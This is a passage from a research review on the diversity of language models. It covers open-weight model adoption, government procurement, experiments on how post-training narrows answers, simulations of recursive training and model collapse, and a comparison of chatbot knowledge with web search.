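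Benchmarks give developers little reason to build a model that complements existing ones. Suppose every leading model gets the same 90 questions right out of 100. A new model that gets only 70 right, including the ten that the others miss, would be valuable as a second opinion but would rank last on a leaderboard.

Starting from someone else's model is much cheaper for a smaller company than pretraining a new one. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, most open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Many of these were format conversions or versions for particular chips. The American chip companies Nvidia and AMD published the most new model repositories, in part to show what their hardware could do.

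Low prices reinforce the pattern. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists a million output tokens at $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and $50 for Claude Fable 5. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a feedback loop in which cheap open models attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and the improvements attract more users.

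High prices can also lead companies to use several models. Long Yue describes "model routing", in which a company sends easy tasks to cheap models and saves expensive ones for complex reasoning or important code. This makes the company less dependent on one supplier, but each task still goes to only one model, so the company can't compare different models' answers to it.

### Chinese models in American companies

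A House report by the Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar examines Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that companies adopt Chinese models for their price, easy customisation and strong performance, and that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative.

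Airbnb's case shows why market records miss much of this use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in any Chinese company's revenue, and each model might count as a single download on Hugging Face.

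Running a model on American servers can keep customers' data away from its developer. The chairmen reply that the model still carries its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that ordinary tests may miss important differences in how it behaves. This can be true even if Chinese models learned much from American ones, as the chairmen claim, because a developer can filter a teacher model's answers. The Olmo 3 team did so to remove answers with Chinese political values. But the chairmen's claim also implies that replacing Qwen with an American model might change the answers about Taiwan without changing much else.

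Some security risks come from open weights rather than from China. According to the report, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The report also cites an American developer's finding that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as a closed American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous to release. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would create a similar risk.

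The chairmen also doubt that the low prices will last. They report that Chinese developers are losing heavily with state support, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep running a version it had already downloaded, but might have to pay more for the next one or spend months replacing the model.

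Removing Chinese models could make the market more or less concentrated. Suppose two American companies have 40% and 30% of a market and a Chinese developer has the other 30%. The effective number of providers is 2.9. If all the Chinese developer's customers move to the largest American company, the number falls to 1.7. If they split equally among five new American developers, it rises to 3.7, though those developers might all distil their models from the same teacher model. A ban might therefore improve security while reducing diversity, unless good alternatives already exist.

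### Governments that buy or build

Governments face a similar choice when they want language models for schools, hospitals or public offices. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several options, including those in the table. The last column adds each option's effect on the diversity of base models.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Adds a new base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
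| Pay a company for each request | Quick to start and needs little hardware | Data leave government networks, and the supplier controls the service | No |
| Pay for a private copy of a model | More privacy and a stable version | Expensive if people use it little | No |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Control over the adapted model at moderate cost | The original training may remain unknown | No |
| Train a model from scratch | Most control over data and values | Very high cost and a need for rare expertise | Yes |

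The cheapest way to buy depends on how much people use the model. If a private copy costs $1 million a year and a company charges $5 per million tokens, the private copy becomes cheaper above 200 billion tokens a year. Building a model costs more than buying one, but it trains local engineers and gives the government more say over what the model learns. Singapore, for example, funds the SEA-LION models to support Southeast Asian languages that many global models handle poorly.

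Lu and colleagues recommend that governments use several suppliers of software, chips and energy, whichever option they choose. This protects them if one supplier fails or raises its prices. But two suppliers may offer adaptations of the same base model, so a government that wants protection against shared mistakes would also have to ask which base model each supplier's product is built on.

Hugging Face (2026) notes that open-weight models let governments train systems on local data under their own laws and rely less on foreign companies. They are still partly dependent if the base model comes from abroad. For instance, the Thai and Nordic models that Chae and colleagues tested were both adapted from Llama, so control of the finished product changed but the base model was still American.

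Companies have also started to sell independence as a product. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that offer "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. It compares these deals to twentieth-century agreements that gave foreign oil companies exclusive rights to land in oil-producing countries. A government may have a data centre on its own territory and still depend on a foreign company for the chips and the model.

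Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because oil companies needed access to a resource in the ground, while AI companies offer to supply the resource themselves. But governments want several things from sovereignty, and a purchase may provide only some of them. A government needs local servers to keep citizens' data within the country, and influence over a model's training to control how the model describes national history. South Korea's interest in domestic models grew after GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed.

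For a small country with a limited budget, adapting Qwen might give schools the best model for the money, but it would leave them dependent on Alibaba for future versions. Buying from an American company might satisfy an ally's security concerns, but data could leave the country and the supplier could change the model. Training a model from scratch would add a new base model to the world's supply. But if it worked poorly, teachers and students would probably go back to ChatGPT, and the country's spending would not have made the models they use more diverse.

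## Experiments on training data, architecture and fine-tuning

A country that trains its own model may still get one that gives much the same answers as every other model. How likely that is depends on which stage of training makes models alike. Before 2025, researchers mostly blamed the later stages, especially training on human preferences.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, the 2024 paper that defined the three forms of within-model pluralism, argues on theoretical grounds that a pretrained model should pick up the spread of opinions among the people who wrote its training data, because pretraining rewards it for producing each continuation as often as it appears in that data. Alignment methods lack this property. Sorensen and colleagues tested the argument by comparing models' survey answers with people's, using a distance that is 0 when the two spreads match. For Google's Gemma 7B,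 the distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 before alignment and 0.52 after it. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The only exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, and the researchers could not confirm that the two GPT-3 versions they compared were the same model before and after alignment.

A base model can look representative just because its answers are nearly random, even if it has learned nothing about people's opinions. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three options, a model that picks at random would need about 17% of its answers moved to other options to match them, while a model that always picks the most popular option would need 50% moved.

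The comparison also treats everything after pretraining as one step. One of the aligned models, Alpaca, was fine-tuned on example answers with no preference training, and its distance from Americans' answers still rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41.

### Similarity after each stage

Some developers release intermediate versions of their models, which lets researchers examine each stage of training separately. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) studied Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers sampled 50 answers from every version for each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a version's answers to the same request.

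| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models already give very similar answers after supervised fine-tuning. This conclusion fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas often score about 0.7 for similarity, so Tülu 3's scores after supervised fine-tuning may show little more than that the answers respond to the same request. Preference optimisation then adds 0.09 or 0.10, though longer answers could account for some of that. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which do not reliably answer requests, so it cannot show how much similarity supervised fine-tuning added.

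Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Think is the reasoning version, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning immediately after pretraining. The table shows each training stage's effect on diversity as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

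| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning on answers from two teacher models, so preference optimisation had little left to remove. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model but used answers from more sources, and diversity recovered from 38% to 62% of the base level. Preference optimisation then removed most of that gain. A researcher who studied only one of these models could reasonably blame supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, depending on which model they chose.

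Broader data probably helped Instruct, but its training examples also differed in other ways, such as leaving out written reasoning. Reasoning does not seem to cause the loss of diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell but its answers stayed just as similar to one another. But Parikh had found that turning reasoning off made many models' one-word answers less conventional, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

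Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) makes a more direct case against alignment. Liu drew ten answers from each model to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. The finished Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with the same meaning on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. This comparison cannot separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of supervised fine-tuning, and ten matching answers may all be correct. The figure was also much lower for the other models, at 5.5% for a small Llama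 model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

### Do base models already share favourites?

All three studies compare a single model's answers with one another. Parikh's census of one-word answers instead compares them with other models' answers, so it is more informative about diversity between models. Parikh gave the 96 prompts to successive versions of three open models. The scores are in bits, and a lower score means a version's answers are more common among the 105 models in the census.

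| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest move towards other models' answers in every case. Part of that move comes from learning to answer questions, so Parikh also examined the probabilities that models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share, but in the largest model it raised the favourite's average probability from 44% to 58%.

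Many models answer "serendipity" when asked to pick any word. The largest Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Later training reduced it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, a simulated tool for generating random words returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. Parikh has not shown that those examples caused the model to favor it.

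### Adding metaphors to the training data

Fortier and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning creates favourites or only brings them out. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small public dataset that contains no requests for metaphors. To teach the format, they added 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used images that the model might be expected to choose for those topics.

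Once the model had learned the format, it showed clear preferences, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow and language to a map. Across the five topics, the most common image accounted for an average of 39% of the answers. Since the added examples contained none of these images, the preferences probably came from pretraining.

The researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic. If the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, but the sixth most common image reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried implausible comparisons with food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not adopt these, and still used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time.

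Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens that conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. Seven copies make up less than 1% of the training set. The same proportion of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data would be about 16,000 examples, and a teacher model that writes hundreds of thousands of answers could repeat one metaphor that often. Nobody has tested whether the proportion or the number of copies matters more at that scale.

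Base models can also strongly favour one answer without fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked Llama's base model to complete a sentence about time, its comparisons included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Under the same conditions, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

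In the researchers' published samples, however, all the fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3 compared time to a river. Pretraining may therefore make several answers likely, with later training determining which one the model gives. If so, two models whose most likely answers differ could give the same answer after similar fine-tuning.

The wording of the prompt also affects how much base models appear to converge, because clichés in a prompt make another cliché more likely. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, 82% of answers about time used a river. When it contained three less conventional ones, 27% did, and 71% used images other than a river or a thief. Base models may also have learned chatbots' habits from text on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

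### How example answers change opinions

A model can learn opinions from data that its developer chose for another purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two public datasets, WildChat (real people's conversations with a chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic examples of everyday tasks). They then asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

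Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share peaked within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

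Fine-tuning on the same dataset moved the opinions of Llama and Qwen models in the same direction, so shared fine-tuning data can make the opinions of unrelated base models more alike.

Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the better and worse answers in each pair tended to differ in tone or length, not in opinion. They describe the changes as minimal, but some were larger. For example, one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

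The researchers then created pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, changed almost nothing because it penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values, but only with suitable pairs and a method that lets the model move far enough.

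### Offering people a wider choice

Zhang and colleagues point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that people can only choose among the answers they see, and they studied how to produce better answers to choose from. They first surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to offer opposite values and a balance between them, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

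The main analysis placed people on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's scores spread across both scales in every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

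The survey probably overstates how much people's values differ. Each person answered only about seven questions for each scale, so people's scores would have varied even if they had chosen at random. People also chose from answers designed to vary, while the models wrote freely. But random choices would not explain why the models' scores fell almost entirely on one side.

Developers usually produce candidates by drawing several independent answers. Suppose each answer has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values. The chance that at least one of four does so is

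$$1 - 0.96^4 \approx 0.15,$$

which matches the average that Zhang and colleagues found. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 independent answers, far more than most people would want to compare.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% by asking one model for four diverse answers at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of answer makes similar ones less likely in the same set. With this method, the share of sets in which at least one answer expressed survival values also rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name either kind of value, so the models could already express them but rarely did by default.

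The researchers then tested whether the wider choice helps models learn. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and made three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from one Llama model, independent answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a target value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons when trained with negatively correlated candidates, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when trained with independent ones.

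One model with the right instruction provided more useful variety than 21 models with ordinary sampling. The experiment shows that models can learn a preference once some candidate answers reflect it. It does not show that people would be happier with the finished models, because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to create the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers see where people disagree. People also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons. A single model trained on everyone's combined choices could still fail to reflect those disagreements.

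### Choosing raters and combining their ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters disagreed on the same answer in about 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups.

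Training on women's ratings made answers 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Answers scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. However, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and its scores may match some groups' views of emotional awareness better than others'. Conservative and Black participants had also rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less.

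The method of combining ratings had a larger effect, as the table shows.

| Method | Reduction in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Take the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Use one person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement improves alignment, but averaging, which removes disagreement, worked almost as well. The consensus method also discarded about 85% of the answers, so models trained on the rest had much less to learn from. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question increased the reduction in toxicity from 19.8 to 24.2 points, which suggests that the strength of people's opinions is useful information. These results don't show that a model serves people with different values better, because lower toxicity was a single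 goal for everyone.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's spread of answers closer to people's if the training data include that spread. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on the percentages of Americans who chose each answer in opinion surveys. The original model's average distance from people's answers was 0.22, where 0 would be a perfect match. After training, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the original model's distance only to 0.17.

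This result shows that supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce diversity. A model that learns one answer to each question will tend to repeat it, but learning how often people give each answer can let a model reproduce their disagreement. This training may have a drawback, since a version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability.

### Does architecture matter?

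The evidence about architecture is thin. A clean experiment would train a transformer and a Mamba model on the same data, put both through the same post-training and compare their answers to contested questions. None of the experiments above does this. Ali and colleagues found consistent effects across seven models, which shows only that their methods work on several models. Bhatia and colleagues used the same fine-tuning data for Llama and Qwen, but both are transformers and their pretraining data differed. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture share more mistakes, but such models often share training data too.

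A related debate concerns networks' internal representations, the patterns of numbers they use to encode words or images. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. Researchers can test this by checking whether two networks treat the same items as similar, for instance whether both place "funeral" closer to "grief" than to "wedding". The hypothesis remains disputed, partly because the results depend on how similarity is measured.

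Even if the hypothesis is correct, models need not share values. Two models could represent religious and secular funerals in the same way, yet one could recommend a religious funeral and the other a secular one.

A model's behaviour can change considerably without a new pretraining run. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but their most common answers in Parikh's census differed in 40 of 96 categories. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third most unusual result among the 105 models. Much of the gap came from more varied sampling, and it narrowed when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer.

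### Changes in wording, ideas and values

Training can make a model's wording more varied but its ideas less varied. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, the Think model scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with 0.23 for the base model. For variety of meaning, it scored 0.20, compared with the base model's 0.54. An AI judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

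Values are harder to assess from such scores. On prompts about contested topics, the variety of meaning in Think's answers fell by 78%, but the answers often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

The table shows what each experiment changed most clearly.

| Change in training | Main effect |
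|---|---|
| Imitating two teacher models (Karouzos and colleagues) | Fewer ideas, with wording that stayed varied |
| Adding one familiar metaphor (Fortier and colleagues) | One idea became much more common |
| Switching between WildChat and Alpaca (Bhatia and colleagues) | Different opinions on contested topics |
| Using pairs with opposing opinions (Bhatia and colleagues) | Large changes in opinion with DPO |
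| Using negatively correlated candidates (Zhang and colleagues) | Models could learn values they seldom expressed |
| Changing the raters (Ali and colleagues) | Small changes in toxicity and emotional awareness |
| Training on survey percentages (Jo) | A spread of opinions closer to people's |

For a country that wants its model to express different values, the evidence therefore supports changing the example answers and preference pairs more strongly than changing the architecture. If the country pretrains a new model but fine-tunes it on the same teachers' answers as everyone else, fine-tuning may remove much of the difference gained in pretraining.

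## Simulations of models that learn from one another

Training one model on another's answers can make the two more alike in a single round, and outside the laboratory the process repeats. People publish what chatbots write, developers collect web pages to train the next model, and that model's users publish its text in turn. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an industry analysis of 900,000 English web pages that a crawler first found in April 2025. A detector flagged 74.2% of them as containing some AI-generated text, though such detectors make mistakes. Researchers can't rerun the web with a different set of models, so they simulate small versions of this loop.

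### Why rare content disappears first

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 texts about funerals describes a sky burial, and that a model learns this frequency exactly. If the model writes 1,000 texts for its successor to learn from, the chance that none of them describes a sky burial is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A custom that appears in 1 in 100 texts has only about a 0.00004 chance of going missing. If it does, the successor has no examples of it and cannot pass it on, so the custom stays lost unless someone adds outside text. A common custom that only becomes rarer in one round can recover in the next.

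Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long this takes when each model learns only from its predecessor's text. If a word occurs $\lambda$ times in the original data, the chance that it survives $k$ rounds is at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda/k}.$$

A word that occurs five times has at least a 39% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that occurs 100 times has at least the same chance of surviving 200. Large collections of text therefore lose words slowly, as long as chance is the only cause of loss.

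Real models can also introduce errors because they are unable to represent their data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate peaks, or because training stops short of the best fit. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the decline that builds up from all these errors "model collapse". Early on, models lose rare content. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

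Their main experiment with language used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and text from Wikipedia. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/34 would have a perplexity of 34, which was OPT-125m's average after training on the real articles. Later generations, which trained only on their predecessors' text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the real articles, the decline was minor.

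Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that discard all earlier data after every round, which developers have no reason to do. Other research has found that models avoid collapse if generated text accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. This kind of collapse matters most for pluralism because a small community's customs and opinions make up little of the training data.

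### Splitting the data among more models

In December 2025, Hodel and West, in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, extended this experiment from one model to several. They ran it once with copies of OPT-125m and once with copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of about the same size. Each run had five steps:

1. Take 7,500 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each and split them at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the model.
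2. Fine-tune each copy on its own share.
3. Give each copy the passages from its original share as prompts, and have it write a 128-token continuation of each.
4. Pool and shuffle all the continuations, then deal them out equally as the next round's training data.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, measuring each copy's perplexity on a separate set of real Wikipedia passages every time.

The total amount of data stays the same, so adding models leaves less for each. The table shows how this affected both families.

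| Number of models | Passages per model | Perplexity in the first round | Trend by the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | Lowest | Getting worse |
| 2 | 3,750 | Low | Getting worse |
| 4 | 1,875 | Higher | Almost flat |
| 16 | About 470 | Highest | Getting better |

Using four models gave the best average performance over all ten rounds. Using a single model gave the best average only over the first three rounds for OPT-125m and the first two for GPT-2. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125m for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

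The best number of models therefore depends on how many rounds one averages over. For example, if a single model started with a perplexity of 40 and worsened by 3 points each round, while a group of models stayed at 50, the single model would have the better average over seven rounds (49) but the worse one over eight (50.5).

Hodel and West's explanation is that text helps a model only if it is closer to the truth than the model already is. A model's own output gives it almost no new information, but another model's output may contain information it never trained on or has since lost. Splitting the data also limits the damage once the generated text is bad enough to do harm, because each model trains on less of it. Neither smaller datasets nor more models could explain the results alone. For instance, two copies trained on the same full dataset still collapsed.

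Hodel and West then varied the set-up.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace 10% of the generated text with real text each round | Perplexity improved, most of all for a single model, but the best number of models still rose over time |
| Make word choice more random | The best number changed little, though the highest setting made perplexity much worse at first |
| Use larger models, with about 350 million parameters | The best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16 |
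| Use more Wikipedia text | The best number rose over shorter periods for the larger OPT model but fell for GPT-2 |
| Pair OPT-125m with GPT-2, without splitting the data | The pair did better than two copies of either model |

The pattern is fairly robust within this kind of experiment. Hodel and West suggest that it would also hold for much larger models and for human text that accumulates over time, but they tested neither. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is about 90 times the size of their largest models, and replacing a tenth of each round's text is different from keeping all the old data and adding to it.

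### Random shares and real communities

Hodel and West compare their split to separate models for different communities and call for policies that encourage such models. But a random split gives every copy roughly the same mixture of passages. If 3% of all the passages are about Islam, then so are about 3% of the passages given to each of four copies, and none learns to write from within the faith. The shuffle after each round then removes any differences between the copies' outputs, whereas a real community would keep training its model on its own writing.

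One of their additional tests more closely resembles real communities. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper text, and tested each on its own kind of text. From the first round, the two specialists did better than a single model trained and tested on both collections. Splitting the data therefore no longer hurts early performance, but encyclopedias and newspapers differ more in subject and style than in values.

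Models with distinct knowledge may become more alike when they learn from one another. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) trained three copies of a 350-million-parameter OPT model on different private data. One copy received school mathematics problems, and the other two each received a different set of science questions. In some runs, the three models' pooled outputs made up half of the training data in each later round. The models improved at one another's tasks, and their performance became similar. In one case, a model's error score on another's task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the specialist's score. Exchanging outputs can therefore spread knowledge while reducing the differences that made the exchange useful. This is mostly a gain for mathematics, but a community that built a model to preserve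 its own outlook might see it as a loss.

Whether a model collapses also depends on which models it learns from. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent these relationships as a graph, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. An archive of human text counts as a stable source because it is never retrained. They prove, for several standard statistical methods, that a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a model that has no stable source to learn from, directly or indirectly. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on A's output and a human archive. A's errors grow and keep passing to B, so both models collapse. Neither would collapse if A also learned from the archive.

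This proof assumes that all the models are trying to learn the same thing. Hodel and West's main test makes a similar assumption by scoring every model against the same Wikipedia passages. A shared target makes sense for facts about chemistry, but a Catholic community and a secular one may want different answers about marriage, and no single collection of text is right for both.

Models that learn from one another can also drift in ways that have little to do with anyone's views. Liu and Han trained eight models from six organisations on a shared pool of their own text for five rounds, and varied how much of it came from Microsoft's Phi-2. Even when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the other models' text moved no closer to Phi-2's than when all eight contributed equally. All eight did drift more slowly, lagging by about two and a half rounds. They drifted mainly by dropping common words such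 as "the" and "of", which fell from 211 per thousand words to 78 when the shares were equal, because a setting penalised repeated words.

A dominant supplier therefore did not make this small ecosystem collapse faster, although Hodel and West found that having fewer models did. Hodel and West removed models, whereas Liu and Han kept all eight and changed only which models wrote the pool. Liu and Han also restarted every model from its original parameters each round, so one supplier's influence could not build up in the others over time. They suggest that models would need to keep their training from earlier rounds to converge on a dominant one.

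### Chatbots compared with a web search

Researchers can test whether people already get a narrower range of information from models without running a simulation. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. They asked each model about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using the same 200 prompts for every topic. They used another language model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, then grouped claims with the same meaning.

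They measured variety with an effective number of claims. If $p_i$ is the share of claims with meaning $i$, this number is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 97% of the total and the other three 1% each, the score is about 1.2. The comparison set was claims from up to 40 top Google results for each topic.

| Source | Average effective number of claims |
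|---|---|
| Typical model, from memory | 940 |
| Typical model, with passages from a web search | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Google's results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, which means GPT-5's answers were 15.7% less varied than Google's results. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly gives the second figure as at least 18.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample captured less of the variety in the web pages than in the models' answers.

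The variety of claims increased over successive releases in every family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is compatible with Parikh's finding that newer OpenAI models gave more conventional one-word answers, since a model can answer "oak" every time it is asked to name a tree and still offer many different facts about the Berlin Wall. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same facts.

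Adding web search results increased variety most for countries whose search results were themselves varied. The researchers ran the searches from the United States. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles about eight countries. For five of the eight, the models reflected the English article significantly more than the one in the local language, and the reverse was true for none. The prompts were in English, so local users writing in Thai or Arabic might get different answers.

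A higher score is not always better, because a false claim on a web page counts as much as a true one. The score also describes 200 answers from one model, while most people read one answer or a few search results. It is calculated for each model separately, so it does not show how much more a person would learn by consulting several.

The study suggests a link with the training loop. Models gained variety from web pages, so they could lose it if other models wrote most of those pages. Wright and colleagues recommend limiting generated text in the collections that models search, but they did not test how much would be too much.

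### Changes in text and changes in people

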